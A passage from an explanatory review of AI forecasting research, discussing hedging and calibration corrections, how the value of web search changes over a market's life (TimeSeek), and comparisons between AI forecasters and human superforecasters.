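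On the 76 easier questions, they found that adding the price didn't improve the AIA Forecaster's own forecasts. But the forecasts in that comparison scored 0.075, the same as those of the model that already had the price. If these are the same forecasts, that would explain why adding the price again didn't help.

Alur and colleagues warn that tests that include market prices can hide differences in skill that matter on questions with no market. The water bill is probably such a question. If a briefing did quote a market price of 12% for it, almost any model that repeated the price would look skilled.

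### Do models hedge?

Alur and colleagues also argue that language models hedge by pulling their forecasts towards 50%. They attribute this to the later stage of training, in which people rate a model's answers. In 2024, Halawi and colleagues had already noticed that their system rarely gave very low probabilities, even when the crowd was almost certain, and they thought safety training might be the cause.

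The paper gives two examples, neither of them convincing. In one, the model put a 60% chance on an index of US corporate bonds rising over a month, and it rose. But the model had found that the index rises in about 61% of months, so its forecast roughly matched the base rate. In the other, it gave a 97% chance that the swimmer César Cielo would still hold the 50-metre freestyle world record a month later, although it had calculated that the record had a better than 99% chance of surviving a typical week. That month included the Paris Olympics, so 97% was reasonable.

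The better evidence comes from the scores. Alur and colleagues corrected the forecasts with Platt scaling, which here means raising the odds to a fixed power:

new odds = (old odds)^√3

A forecast of 70% has odds of 7:3, or 2.33. Raising those odds to the power of the square root of 3, about 1.73, gives 4.34, which is a probability of 81%. Similarly, 30% becomes 19%, 90% becomes 98%, and 50% stays the same. On the 498 questions, the correction improved the score from 0.1140 to 0.1076, about two-thirds of the improvement from search. The exponent came from earlier theoretical work on combining forecasts and was not fitted to these questions.

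The correction helps only if the forecasts are too cautious. Moving 70% to 81% improves the forecast when events forecast at 70% happen more than about 76% of the time, the midpoint of the two. If they happen 70% of the time, the correction makes an accurate forecast overconfident.

A year later, *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026), another paper from Bridgewater's lab, applied the same correction to forecasts that GPT-5.1 made after searching the web. On 1,587 newer ForecastBench questions, the correction worsened the Brier score from 0.1517 to 0.1542.

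The two results may differ because the AIA Forecaster corrected a forecast based on ten runs, while the 2026 paper seems to have corrected single runs. Averages of forecasts tend to be too cautious. Suppose two agents start from 50%, and each finds a different piece of evidence that justifies 70%. Someone who had both pieces would multiply the odds, 7:3 times 7:3, and forecast 84%. The average of the two forecasts is still 70%, which the correction raises to 81%.

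Human forecasts support this explanation. Alur and colleagues also tried the correction on the superforecasters' median forecasts and found that an exponent of 1.72 worked best, almost exactly the one they had used for the AI. No one had trained the superforecasters to hedge, so at least part of what looks like hedging comes from combining forecasts. The best exponent for the AI was 2.27, so the models may also have been somewhat more cautious than the superforecasters.

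A single run has the opposite problem, because the correction exaggerates its large random variation. Yuan, Alur and colleagues had GPT-5.1 separately forecast events and their opposites, whose probabilities should add up to 100%. The totals were typically off by about 22 points, or about 11 after averaging ten runs. Averaging alone improved the Brier score to 0.1417. The paper doesn't report results for the corrected average, which would be the fairest comparison with the AIA Forecaster.

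Other differences could also matter. The 2026 paper used a different model, and its prompt warned that scoring would penalise overconfidence. Halawi and colleagues found that their system was already well calibrated and that standard corrections didn't help.

These results and the overconfident answers in KalshiBench don't support a general rule that language models hedge. The live test doesn't fit that rule either, because a model that stayed near 50% without news would have scored about 0.25, not 0.361. The AIA Forecaster's correction may have made the actual score worse, since it would have pushed the wrong forecasts further towards 0 or 1.

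### Five dates in the life of a market

The tests described so far compare search with no search at one moment or averaged over several. *TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) tests how the value of search changes as a question approaches resolution. It uses 150 Kalshi markets that resolved between October 2025 and January 2026, with 30 each on politics, sports, the economy, science and technology, and financial markets. Ten models forecast each market with and without web search at five points: the day after it opened, a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through, and the day before it closed. The models never saw the market price.

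The scores are Brier skill scores measured against the market price at that moment, not the base rate. A score above zero means the model beat the price. The table shows five of the ten models, all with search.

| Model | Day after opening | 25% | 50% | 75% | Day before close |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.167 | 0.059 | −0.136 | −0.165 | −0.829 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.118 | −0.022 | −0.311 | −0.579 | −0.942 |
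| GPT-5.2 | 0.085 | −0.095 | −0.344 | −0.595 | −0.960 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −0.084 | −0.250 | −0.373 | −0.510 | −0.734 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.132 | −0.401 | −0.955 | −1.018 | −1.334 |

Four of the ten models beat the price on the day after opening, and none came close on the last day. The models' forecasts improved as they learned from the news, but the price improved more because traders learned more. Suppose the price has a Brier score of 0.20 at the start and 0.05 at the end, when the outcome is nearly certain. A model whose Brier score goes from 0.167 to 0.091 has almost halved its error, yet its skill score relative to the price falls from about 0.17 to −0.83.

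Lee and colleagues suggest that early prices are weak because few people have traded yet. Leakage may be another reason the models beat them. The latest training cutoff among the models was October 2025, and half of the markets were open for 89 days or longer, so many must have opened before some of the models' training data ended. Training text up to October includes three months of news that traders in July did not have, and a date filter on searches can't remove it from the model. This could also explain why GPT-5.2 beat the opening price by more without search (0.125) than with it (0.085).

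Search improved every model's score over the five dates combined, but in 6 of the 50 combinations of model and date, the model did better without it. Three of those six were on the day after opening, when little had yet happened for a search to find. On the last day, search helped all ten models by a lot.

The value of search also depended on the subject. The table shows how much search changed the skill score, averaged over the ten models.

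| Subject | Average change with search | Models that improved |
|---|---|---|
| The economy | +0.96 | 10 of 10 |
| Sports | +0.39 | 10 of 10 |
| Financial markets | +0.07 | 5 of 10 |
| Science and technology | −0.03 | 4 of 10 |
| Politics | −0.08 | 3 of 10 |

On politics, GPT-5.2 almost matched the price without search (−0.005) but fell far behind it with search (−0.484). Lee and colleagues suggest that political outcomes depend more on information that never reaches the public web. Another possible explanation is that economic questions often depend on a published figure, which a search either finds or doesn't, while political news is full of plans and threats, like the one that misled Opus 4.6 about the Nigerian strike.

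The pattern is closer to Karkar and Chopra's results with ten snippets than to Yang and colleagues', in which news helped forecasts more in politics than in sports. With 30 markets per subject and no margins of error, TimeSeek can't show which pattern holds, especially since all ten models answered the same questions.

Models did best against the market when traders were unsure. When the price was between 40% and 60%, seven of the ten models beat it, and Claude Opus 4.5 had a skill score of 0.301. When the price was below 10% or above 90%, all ten did much worse than the price. Halawi and colleagues saw a milder version of this pattern in 2024, when their system slightly beat the crowd on questions that the crowd put between 30% and 70%, scoring 0.238 against 0.240 (lower is better).

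Claude's disagreements with the market followed the same pattern. When it differed by more than 20 points from a price near 50%, it was right 81% of the time, compared with only 20% when it differed that much from a near-certain price. A near-certain price usually reflects decisive news or a very lopsided base rate, which a model that disagrees has most likely missed.

More searching didn't reliably help. Claude's skill score was best when it ran four to seven searches (0.109) and worse when it ran thirteen or more (−0.115). But Claude chose how many searches to run, and it may have run more on harder questions.

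### How full research compares with human experts

On ForecastBench, the AIA Forecaster scored 0.1076 and the superforecasters' median 0.1110, a difference that could easily be luck. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* extended the claim to leading models in general. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' forecasts and so has an interest in the answer, disputes this in *Not So Fast*. It fairly objects that the human forecasts date from 2024 and that the institute had not collected new ones. It also says that AI has not matched its forecasters in client work, though it admits that the sample is small.

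Metaculus avoids this problem by having people and AI forecast the same new questions each season. In the second quarter of 2025, its team of professionals was 20 points per question ahead of a team of the best bots. In spring 2026 the gap was 1.25 points, with a margin of error running from a 4.87-point lead for the professionals to a 2.37-point lead for the bots. In summer the gap was 0.26 points. Wilson gives the summer gap a p-value of 0.935, which means that two equally good teams would differ by at least that much about 94% of the time.

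Human professionals took the top four individual places and six of the top ten, down from nine in spring. A team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12 points per question, so the tie applies only to the best bots, not to AI forecasters in general. Good Judgment adds that Metaculus's questions are all short-term, which limits what they show about forecasts for years ahead.

Metaculus also surveys the people who build the bots. Of the 39 who answered after the autumn 2025 tournament, 29 had won prizes. Metaculus concluded that once everyone uses a leading model, how a bot is built around it matters much more. *FutureEval* reports that winners used an average of about 1.7 research sources and the others 1.0, and that no search provider was consistently better than the others. Agentic search tended to beat a single round of retrieval, as it did in Bridgewater's tests. These are correlations,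 and people who connect their bots to several sources may also take more care over everything else.

Most winners also averaged several forecasts, recalibrated the result, and set a minimum and a maximum. These limits counteract a correction like Bridgewater's, which pushes forecasts towards 0 and 1. A builder who uses both assumes that the model's forecasts are too cautious in the middle of the scale and too extreme at the ends.
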